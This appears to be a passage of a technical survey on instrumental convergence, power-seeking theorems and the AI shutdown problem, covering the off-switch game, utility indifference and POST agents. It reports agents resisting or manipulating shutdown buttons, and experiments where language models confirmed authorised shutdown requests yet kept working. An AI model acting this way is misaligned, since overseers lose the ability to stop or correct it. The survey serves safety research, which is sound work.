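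The modeller decides, though, how much the agent loses by extracting resources. A cheap lunch by definition involves no lasting loss, and nobody resists the agent unless the modeller writes resistance into the rules for the region. The agent also knows exactly what every action will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that "most" agents would have a strong incentive to gather resources, but their theorem covers agents that care little enough about the region where people live, and it includes no way of measuring how common those agents are.

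### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, found a way to count goals in Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Each state usually has a reward, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards, so Bellman's equation applies. Turner and colleagues left the rewards unspecified and asked which actions are optimal for most possible reward assignments.

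They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)],

where V(*s*) is the highest expected total reward from state *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, and the average runs over reward functions. The factor in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in which the agent can stay, or from which it can move to one other place and stay there, has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

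The main theorems don't depend on a particular distribution of rewards. Suppose an agent is at a fork where the right-hand path has a copy of everything on the left. That is, we can pair up states so that whatever the agent could do on the left, it could also do on the right with the paired states swapped. Suppose too that the agent can reach these states only through the fork. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of paired states makes right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so among all the ways of shuffling a given list of rewards between states, at least as many favour right as favour left.

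For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, only the final outcome matters. Suppose one branch keeps three final outcomes open and the other leads to a single outcome, such as shutdown. Under permutation symmetry, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, ignoring ties, so the best outcome is on the larger branch with probability 3/4. The utilities needn't be independent, and the sizes of the gaps between them don't matter because the agent can reach any of the three outcomes with certainty.

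An optimal action can still lead to less POWER than an alternative. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. But if rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because going north is a detour for most reward functions.

### How finely to divide the outcomes

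The figure of 3/4 depends on dividing the future into four outcomes. If the agent can choose any of nine farewell messages to display as it shuts down, and we count each as a separate outcome, there are twelve outcomes, and the probability that the best one is among the three that avoid shutdown falls to 1/4. If we instead count shutdown as one outcome and divide each of the other three into ten that the agent can choose between, the probability rises to 30/31, or about 97%.

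Splitting an outcome has a different effect if the agent can't choose between the parts. If a random number generator picks the farewell message, shutting down is a single lottery whose utility is the average over the nine messages. If the utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, the branch with three outcomes is better about 86% of the time, because averaging makes a very high utility for shutdown less likely, while the agent can still pick the best outcome on the other branch.

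Thorstad uses the same sensitivity in an objection to Turner and colleagues. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave them. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem most reward functions favour going there at least as much as staying in the outside world. This seems to imply that we could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland.

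An obvious reply is that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar all these states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but points out that it gives up on counting states. If an agent may value a thousand dreams like a single shutdown, we also have to ask how many of the states outside Dreamland it values alike, and we can't answer that without knowing something about its goals.

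We could give simple goals more weight. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines a convergent strategy as one that is likely to be best for most goals with a compact description. Making paperclips is such a goal, and it doesn't distinguish between counting 4,000 sheep and counting 4,001, so extra dreams wouldn't make Dreamland more attractive to an agent with that goal. However, shuffling the utilities of a simple goal usually produces a complicated one, so permutation symmetry fails if simple goals are more likely, and the proof that swaps rewards between paired states no longer works.

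### Decision-makers that don't maximise

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about optimal policies, which real training rarely produces. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability that the agent brings about each outcome. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a fixed way of shuffling the parameter turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If there are *n* such shuffles and no two ever give the same result, then within each family of shuffled settings, at least *n* times as many favour B as favour A.

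In the simplest example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them and a piece of fruit is best in the other four, so a maximiser survives in four of the six. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also survives in four of the six. An agent that ignores the utilities and picks an outcome at random survives with probability 2/3. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that runs into the ghost whatever the utilities, because that agent isn't retargetable.

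The result also depends on what the agent's goals are about. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has five possible first moves. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down a ladder, so four of the five moves are fatal. If the reward depends only on the first move, most ways of assigning rewards lead the agent to choose a fatal one. If the reward depends on where the agent ends up, most lead it to climb down and survive. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents less worrying, but also less useful, when their actions are retargetable and their final outcomes aren't.

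Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, can't train an agent to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms doesn't make the agent leave. Suppose a better algorithm can explore far enough to find a sword outside. Its agent stays in the first room if a key there is worth more than the sword, and leaves if the two values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli extend this idea to real-world agents and power over people, but they describe that step as speculation. The step requires that different rewards in training give an agent different internal goals.

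In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Training can change the count a great deal, depending on which utilities it fixes. Suppose it gives an agent a utility of 0.9 for shutting down, and leaves the utilities of three unfamiliar outcomes independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of the three is better than shutting down is 27%. If training gave shutting down a utility of 0.5 instead, the chance would be 88%. Symmetry among the unfamiliar outcomes doesn't help here unless we also know how they compare with shutting down.

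### Four kinds of power

In each situation in Tarsney's decision trees, the agent chooses from a set of lotteries over final outcomes. He asks what an expected utility maximiser with a random utility function would do. The distribution over utility functions must satisfy permutation symmetry, must not rule out any range of utilities in advance, and must give zero probability to the agent valuing every outcome equally. It need not be uniform, and the utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

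Tarsney considers a random agent choosing between two situations, one of which gives it more power. He calls convergence weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose that situation as the other, strict if it is more likely to choose it, and absolute if it chooses it with probability 1. Each has to hold for every distribution that meets his conditions. How strong the convergence is depends on what "more power" means.

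| Definition | The agent has more power if | Strongest convergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | it can bring about all the same lotteries and at least one more | strict |
| Interiority | all the old lotteries lie inside the new set and none is on its edge | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling outcomes | weak |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling outcomes | strict |

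The proof for inclusion uses a separating hyperplane. Let *l* be a lottery in the larger set but not the smaller one. The smaller set is convex and compact, because a finite tree has finitely many strategies without randomisation and the agent can randomise between them. A flat boundary therefore separates it from *l*. The direction across this boundary towards *l* gives a number for each outcome, which we can use as that outcome's utility. With these utilities, *l* has higher expected utility than every lottery in the smaller set.

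If *l* wins by δ, it still wins after we change each utility by less than δ/2. The larger set is therefore strictly better throughout a region of utility functions, and by Tarsney's conditions that region has positive probability. Under any other utility function, the larger set is at least as good, because it includes the smaller one. Let *q* be the total probability that the larger set is strictly better. A random agent that tosses a coin when the two are tied chooses the larger set with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, which is more than one half.

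Suppose the smaller set lets an agent choose outcome A or B, and the larger one adds C. An agent with random preferences likes C best with probability 1/3. Otherwise the two sets are equally good and it picks between them at random, so it chooses the larger set with probability 2/3 overall. Now suppose that instead of C itself, the larger set only adds the option of taking A or B with a 1% chance of getting C instead. The agent still chooses the larger set with probability 2/3. But it gains at most 1% of the difference in value between its best and worst outcomes, so a small disadvantage to the larger set would be enough to make it choose the smaller one.

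Interiority guarantees the choice because, whatever the agent's best lottery in the smaller set, the larger set lets it move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would also accept some small risk to get this kind of power. An all-purpose resource such as money or computing power might provide such power if it helped with every possible goal.

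Relabelling outcomes lets us compare options that don't overlap, but the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the first option is a lottery that gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between a lottery with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels A and B in the first option, its lottery becomes one of the two in the second. But every agent that prefers A to B takes the first option, and every agent that prefers B to A takes the second, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either, despite the extra lottery in the second.

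With permuted interiority, an agent is strictly more likely to choose the more powerful option, though not certain to. Suppose one option is a fixed lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 10% chance each of B and C. The other lets the agent choose any lottery close to an 80% chance of B and a 10% chance each of A and C. An agent that cares only about A takes the fixed lottery. An agent that values A and B almost equally may prefer the other option because it can adjust the probabilities. Agents like this make the flexible option the more likely choice overall.

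Dmitri Gallow warns in *Instrumental Divergence* that results like these can be too easy. If we define power as the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, it follows that power is useful, and we learn very little. Tarsney agrees that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they also bear on what agents would give up or risk for power, and that they cover some of Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples. If an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, surviving gives it every lottery that its destruction would, and usually more. Free information also never leaves an agent worse off, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. But Tarsney accepts that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so the lotteries one option offers will rarely include all those offered by another.

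Tarsney also notes that the philosopher Nate Sharadin is sceptical of instrumental convergence arguments in general. Any such argument has to specify what the agent would do otherwise. Acquiring money may raise an agent's chances of success compared with doing nothing, but not compared with spending the same time working directly on its goal. Tarsney's definitions deal with this by comparing the two situations the agent is choosing between, but they leave many pairs of situations unranked.

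### Situations that power can't rank

We might hope for a better measure, one that ranks every pair of situations by power and always makes a random agent more likely to choose the higher-ranked one. Tarsney proves that no such measure exists. With three outcomes, his proof compares two options:

- Remove an outcome. The agent picks one outcome to rule out, and the other two then have a probability of 1/2 each.
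- Boost an outcome. The agent picks one outcome to have a probability of 3/5, and the other two have 1/5 each.

Some agents assign utility 1 to two of the three outcomes and 0 to the other. Such an agent gets an expected utility of 1 by removing the bad outcome and 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 by boosting a good one. Other agents assign utility 1 to only one outcome. They get 3/5 by boosting it and 1/2 by removing one of the others. Permutation symmetry allows both kinds of agent, because it requires every outcome to be equally likely to be good but doesn't fix how many are good. A distribution can meet all of Tarsney's conditions while consisting almost entirely of either kind.

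More generally, let the worst outcome have utility 0, the best 1, and the one in between *m*. Removing the worst outcome gives an expected utility of (1 + *m*)/2, and boosting the best gives 3/5 + *m*/5, so the agent prefers removing the worst if *m* is above 1/3. If utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, two thirds of agents have this preference. But that proportion depends on the uniform distribution, and not knowing which outcomes an agent likes doesn't justify assuming that distribution.

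Tarsney considers a natural candidate for a complete measure of power: the highest probability that the agent could give to an event, averaged over all events. The average is about 0.69 for removing an outcome and 0.65 for boosting one, so removal gives more power by this measure. Yet if most agents are satisfied by only one outcome, most will choose the boost.

The problem mostly disappears for an agent that could get near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. If we add an option that gives the agent's chosen outcome a probability of 95% and the other two 2.5% each, every agent that doesn't value all the outcomes equally prefers this option to the boost. An agent also prefers it to removing an outcome unless *m* is above about 0.95. With independent uniform utilities, only about 5% of agents would rather remove an outcome, namely those that like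 their top two outcomes almost equally.

Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power predicts more about AI systems if some of them have a good chance of near-absolute power than if they operate in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't come close to that and seeking power carries great risks.

### Whether an agent would try to take control

Thorstad observes that he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. The money would help with many of his goals, but he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Whether robbing a bank or taking computing time without permission is worthwhile depends on what the agent would lose by trying and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

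Suppose an agent can accept the world as it is or try to take control. If it succeeds, it can choose any of ten outcomes, including the present world. If it fails, it gets a utility of 0. Let the utilities of the ten outcomes be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With guaranteed success, 90% of such agents would take control, because the present world is the best of the ten a tenth of the time. If the chance of success is *p*, a proportion 0.9 × *p* would try. This is because, when the present world isn't the best outcome, its utility is equally likely to be any fraction of the best one's, so the attempt is worthwhile with probability *p*. With a 10% chance of success, only 9% of these agents would try, although 90% would benefit from having control.

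This calculation assumes that every agent dislikes failure. Full permutation symmetry doesn't allow that, because it makes failure as likely as any other outcome to be the agent's favourite. To include a penalty for failure in the model, we have to assume something about what the agent wants. Tarsney leaves to future work the question of how often agents would seek power when they are unlikely to succeed and failure would leave them worse off.

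Agents might also dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney tentatively replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to be averse to power-seeking than attracted to it. Agents would then still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful option, though no definition of power could make the choice certain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result about agents that care a little suggests a different reply, that a scruple protects people only if it outweighs what the agent could gain. But the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent's concern for people to be as small as 5 when the gain is 10.

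Even an agent that seeks power might not take it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care about the distant future almost as much as the present would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove this. Thorstad adds that their results about shutdown would help explain why an agent that wanted to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to.

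Gallow accepts that agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might close some options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He also distinguishes between preserving options and making them as likely as possible to last. One reply to his example is that an agent in control could let people carry on as before, so taking control needn't remove the option of interacting with them. This reply works only if the agent takes control in a way it can undo. If it had to kill people, it would permanently lose every future that includes them.

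### Whether symmetry over goals is reasonable

An agent acts on its own utility function, so Thorstad asks why it matters what the agent would do if its utilities were shuffled among the outcomes. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways of shuffling these numbers favour a crime, the same proportion as in the case where one branch leads to three outcomes and another leads to one. But he could not easily have ended up with most of the shuffled values. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making him more likely to commit one.

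The best reply is that symmetry describes what we should expect before learning anything about an agent's goals. If most goals make power worth seeking, developers need evidence that training has produced one that doesn't, and it may be hard to be very confident of this before deployment. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but may struggle to avoid ones that encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents will have anything like random goals, and he is unsure whether alignment will be hard. But he thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

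Thorstad thinks training already provides a good deal of evidence. He told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that its own elimination would be better than disempowering humanity. The exchange shows that the model recognised the plan was terrible, but a reply in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a real opportunity.

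None of these theorems requires utility to be smooth in outcomes. The results about "most goals" combine maximisation, or at least retargetability, with permutation symmetry over goals. Expecting smooth utilities is a reason to doubt that symmetry. Suppose a hundred outcomes differ only in the temperature of a room, and an agent's utility rises gradually to a peak at 20 degrees, then falls gradually. Shuffling those utilities among the temperatures almost always gives a function that jumps up and down from one temperature to the next. Anyone who expects agents to have smooth preferences about temperature must consider such shuffled functions much less likely than the original.

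Symmetry is easier to defend between a few very different outcomes, when we have no idea which the agent would prefer. A developer who has trained an agent on a large number of human judgements knows more than that, but may still not know whether the agent's preferences make it more or less likely to seek power.

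## When a maximiser lets itself be switched off

Shutdown leaves an agent with almost no options, so an agent with almost any goal has some reason to avoid it. A designer could try to remove this reason by making shutdown part of the objective. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines the consequences of doing so. It calls an AI system corrigible if the system cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and treats shutdown as a small example of the wider problem of corrigibility.

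In this model the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and then the agent acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions. One describes the task and may contain mistakes, and the other rewards the agent for shutting down. The agent maximises the task utility if the programmers don't press the button and the shutdown utility if they do.

Adding a constant to a utility function normally changes none of an agent's choices, but here adding one to the shutdown utility changes how much the agent wants someone to press the button. Suppose the task is worth 10 to the agent, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent doesn't interfere. The agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but interfering reduces the value of the task to 9. The table gives the agent's expected utility.

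| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An agent that gets a utility of 4 for shutting down interferes to keep running, while one that gets 20 interferes to make itself shut down. If the second agent couldn't reach the button, it might do something harmful so that the programmers would press it. The agent leaves the button alone only if shutting down has a utility between 7.75 and 10.25. The less utility it loses by interfering, the more this range narrows around 10.

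In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI systems that want to shut down. If such a system became capable enough to escape human control, it would switch itself off. They accept that it would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, but argue that this problem is not so serious.

### Utility indifference

Even a payoff of exactly 10 stops working when circumstances change. If the agent wins a lottery and can now get 50 from the task, it again has a reason to prevent shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined people guarding an AI with a detonator, and suggested making the AI indifferent so that it would have no reason to seize the detonator. Soares and colleagues examine a version of this idea that updates the shutdown payoff after the agent's first action, *a*. If someone presses the button, the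 agent receives

U_shutdown + E[U_task | no press, *a*] − E[U_shutdown | press, *a*].

The last term cancels what the agent expects to get from shutting down, and the middle term replaces it with what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it has no incentive to change the probability of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then its first action has fixed the middle and last terms, and only U_shutdown depends on what it does next.

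But before anyone presses the button, this agent behaves exactly like one that is certain nobody will. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines stop on shutdown would slow the task down at all, the agent will leave that feature out. It will do so even if the shutdown utility includes a huge penalty for machines that keep running, because the correction offsets the penalty.

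The agent also has a reason to "manage the news", which means arranging to get good evidence about an outcome without improving the outcome. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then an unpressed button implies heads, so its expected task utility given no press is 10. The correction makes shutdown worth 10 too, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

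Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning might fix the coin problem. The agent would consider what would happen if nobody pressed the button, rather than what it could infer from nobody pressing it. They find the machinery problem harder, because an agent that acts exactly like a task maximiser until someone presses the button can't also spend effort keeping the button effective. They also reject penalties for manipulation, since the agent would still have a reason to look for manipulation that the penalties don't cover. Finally, they point out that "shut down" is hard to define, because an agent that stops all its machinery at once might endanger people nearby.

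### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, instead model a robot that maximises a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action has utility U for the human, and switching off has utility 0.

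In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks U, the booking's utility to Alice, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking straight away has an expected utility of 10, and switching off has a utility of 0. If Rob defers to Alice, she approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, more than either alternative, so Rob defers.

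This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A human who always decides correctly turns U into max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. That is never below U and never below 0, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Like Good's theorem, this is a result about the value of free information, which here is Alice's answer. The proof relies on expected utility being linear in probabilities and doesn't require the utility function to be smooth.

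The advantage of deferring over booking is the probability that booking would be a mistake times the average size of the mistake, here 0.4 × 20 = 8. If Rob instead thinks U is between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5, so he still defers but gains only 0.5. If he were certain of U, he would gain nothing by deferring.

It also matters that Alice's decision depends on U. If lightning were as likely to switch Rob off before a good booking as before a bad one, waiting to see whether it struck would never be better than choosing the better of booking and switching off. An agent with a fixed utility function treats the off switch much like lightning, as an interruption that carries no information about the value of its work.

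### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability *q*, whatever U is. In the −40 to 60 case, she approves good bookings with probability 1 − *q* and bad ones with probability *q*, so deferring is worth

(1 − *q*) × 18 − *q* × 8 = 18 − 26*q*.

When *q* is above about 0.31, giving Alice the choice is worth less than 10, the value of booking straight away. A robot whose only goal is to help Alice then does better by not giving her the choice.

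With U between −10 and 90, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41*q*, so booking is better once the error rate *q* exceeds about 1.2%. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses this case to distinguish deferring from learning. If *q* is 2% and Alice refuses, Rob should still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 to her, because her refusal may well be a mistake. By Good's theorem, hearing her answer can't make Rob worse off if he remains free to ignore it, but deferring takes that freedom away.

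Assuming a constant error rate may be too pessimistic, since people are less likely to make a mistake when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the human approve an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10 in the −40 to 60 case, Alice is wrong about 14% of the time, mostly about bookings that hardly matter to her. Deferring is then worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if she made mistakes at the same overall rate regardless of the stakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

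Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Neth accepts that a robot with reasonable beliefs can be right to ignore a person's mistakes. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function. If people can make mistakes, designers instead have to give the robot sensible initial beliefs about human preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

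Neth also doubts that AI agents will always value information. Agents can fail to value it if they violate independence, lack precise probabilities, or aren't certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Exact Bayesian updating requires too much computation for most realistic problems.

Designers could give the robot a stronger incentive to defer by making it less certain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, because it is worse at choosing what to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

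### Mistaken beliefs and private information

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey showed that programming errors can remove the incentive to obey. Suppose a mistake leaves Rob unsure of U's exact value but certain that it is between 10 and 60. He will treat any refusal as an error, so he has no reason to ask. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point about an AI designed to maximise people's "internal satisfaction". It would have reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist attempts to stop it drugging people. Carey argued for systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified component works, even if the rest of their model of human values is wrong.

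The incentive to defer can also fade as the robot learns. In the original game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might prefer to stay in control while it learned from them. Once it knew U for certain, it would gain nothing by deferring and would lose if the human could make mistakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) likewise find that when the human is imperfectly rational, the AI leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her utility.

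The human in the original game knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) lets the robot know things that she doesn't. Suppose Rob has learned that the hotel is worth 30 to Alice, but she can't check this and would turn it down because of its old reviews. Deferring to her gets her 0, so Rob does better for her by booking the hotel, even though her decision is rational given what she knows.

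Garber et al. find that communication between Alice and Rob, the AI, never lowers their shared expected payoff, but that limited communication can make Rob defer less. This could happen, for example, if Alice's message gives Rob the information he would have deferred to get. He then knows what she knows in addition to what he already knew, so he gains nothing by letting her decide. A designer who wants people to keep control therefore can't assume that a change that raises the expected payoff in the model will also strengthen the AI's incentive to defer.

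*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, the AI either acts on its own or asks for oversight. Its incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned, so it doesn't need to be uncertain about what the human wants, but designers have to get those rewards right.

### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult, none of which requires the agent to be a full expected utility maximiser.

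Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, states the main theorem's assumptions. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of a better lottery, and is indifferent to shifts in probability between lotteries it considers equally good. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It cares about the results of interfering with the shutdown button but not about the interference itself. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one.

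The agent leaves the button alone only if it has neither preference. If its preferences are complete, it must then be exactly indifferent, and a small change can end that indifference. Suppose it is indifferent between shutting down and running for another hour to collect ten coins. It prefers eleven coins to ten, so by transitivity it prefers running and collecting eleven coins to shutting down. The extra coin gives it a reason to protect itself from shutdown. Thornley's other theorems suggest that such agents will often interfere with the button even when this requires some sacrifice. The more an agent values the future, the more it will sacrifice.

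An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid this. It may prefer eleven coins to ten, yet have no preference between shutting down and getting either amount. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of the agent's run to its shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with such preferences maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

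Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if people shut it down after a day and 100 if they do so after a week, and the two are equally likely. By giving up 1 unit, it could make the later shutdown almost certain. An ordinary maximiser would do this, because its expected utility would rise from 55 to about 99. A POST agent compares 9 with 10 for shutdown after a day, and 99 with 100 for shutdown after a week. Giving up the unit makes it worse off in both comparisons, so it doesn't try to delay shutdown.

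### Tests of POST training

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. trained simple agents to choose at random between run lengths by giving them less reward for lengths they had already chosen often. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They learned to collect coins effectively within each run length and to vary the length.

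In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to larger agents and four language models. They then gave the language models a new kind of problem, in which a model could pay to influence when shutdown happened. A post about the paper reports that the models influenced shutdown 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with a conventional reward. When influencing shutdown offered little expected gain, the difference was 17 to 27 points. This is evidence that the training carries over to new situations, but a designer would need a much larger drop than 5 points to rely on it.

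In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) also tested whether agents obey shutdown requests in the middle of a task, using seven models. They inserted requests into records of agents working on coding and computer tasks, and gave the agents a tool for checking that each request was authorised. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't comply, explaining that they were prioritising unfinished work. This resembles the behaviour of an agent whose objective counts only the task, but it could also mean that the agent had learned to finish what it starts and was unsure which instruction took priority. Thorstad describes an earlier experiment in which several models resisted shutdown, and a follow-up in which clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

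### Objections to Thornley's approach

Thorstad argues that Thornley's main theorem leaves out the effect of a request. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to shut down once someone asks it to. The request is evidence that carrying on could be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it ignored the request. Such an agent violates Thornley's assumption that interfering with the shutdown button doesn't matter to the agent in itself.

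Thornley thinks it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to interfering with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that agents need this specific training only if they are otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after a clear warning, which nobody has established. This is a fair criticism if the theorem is used to argue that catastrophe is likely. But a designer wants the button mainly in case training has given the agent the wrong goals, and she can't assume that such an agent will respect her wishes.

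Thorstad also objects to how much a POST agent can give up. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. A POST agent that picks each length half the time collects 50.5 on average. It still counts as fully "useful" by Cullen and colleagues' measure, because it does as well as possible within each length. The number of coins it gives up can grow without limit as the long run becomes more rewarding, though with two lengths it always gets at least half of the maximum. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Whether the loss is acceptable depends partly on how often good work requires an agent to keep itself running.

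A POST agent may manage the news as well. Suppose it gives short and long runs equal weight, however likely each is, and the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 otherwise. If the length of the run is unrelated to the coin, the agent's weighted average is 5. If it instead arranges to have a long run only when the coin lands heads and a die shows six, long runs are worth 10 and short ones about 4.5 on average, so the weighted average rises to about 7.3. The agent prefers this arrangement because it ignores how unlikely long runs have become, just as Soares and colleagues' agent liked the mechanical arm.

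Critics also worry that a POST agent might create other agents that do resist shutdown. Defenders reply that the agent would struggle to align its successors, as humans do, and that it wouldn't go to the trouble of hiding what it was doing, so people would probably notice. A separate dispute is whether incomplete preferences lead agents into strictly dominated choices. Petersen argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that they don't.

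### Ranking several utility functions in strict order

Other researchers keep complete preferences and put obedience above everything else. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi gives an agent five separate utility functions for, in order of priority, deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. A lower one is supposed to matter only when the higher ones don't settle the choice. He proves that such an agent defers in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. For agents that act over many steps and learn their utility functions imperfectly, he proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

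An agent that follows the order strictly violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom. It would give up the entire task to reduce its chance of disobeying by one in a trillion. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

Nayebi implements the order with large differences in weight, which produces an ordinary utility function. Suppose the task adds at most 1 to the agent's utility and disobeying subtracts 100. The agent will never choose an action that is certain to disobey, but it will accept an extra 0.1% chance of disobeying, which lowers its expected utility by 0.1, to gain 0.5 on the task. Larger differences in weight make such trades rarer and bring the agent closer to checking its off switch forever.

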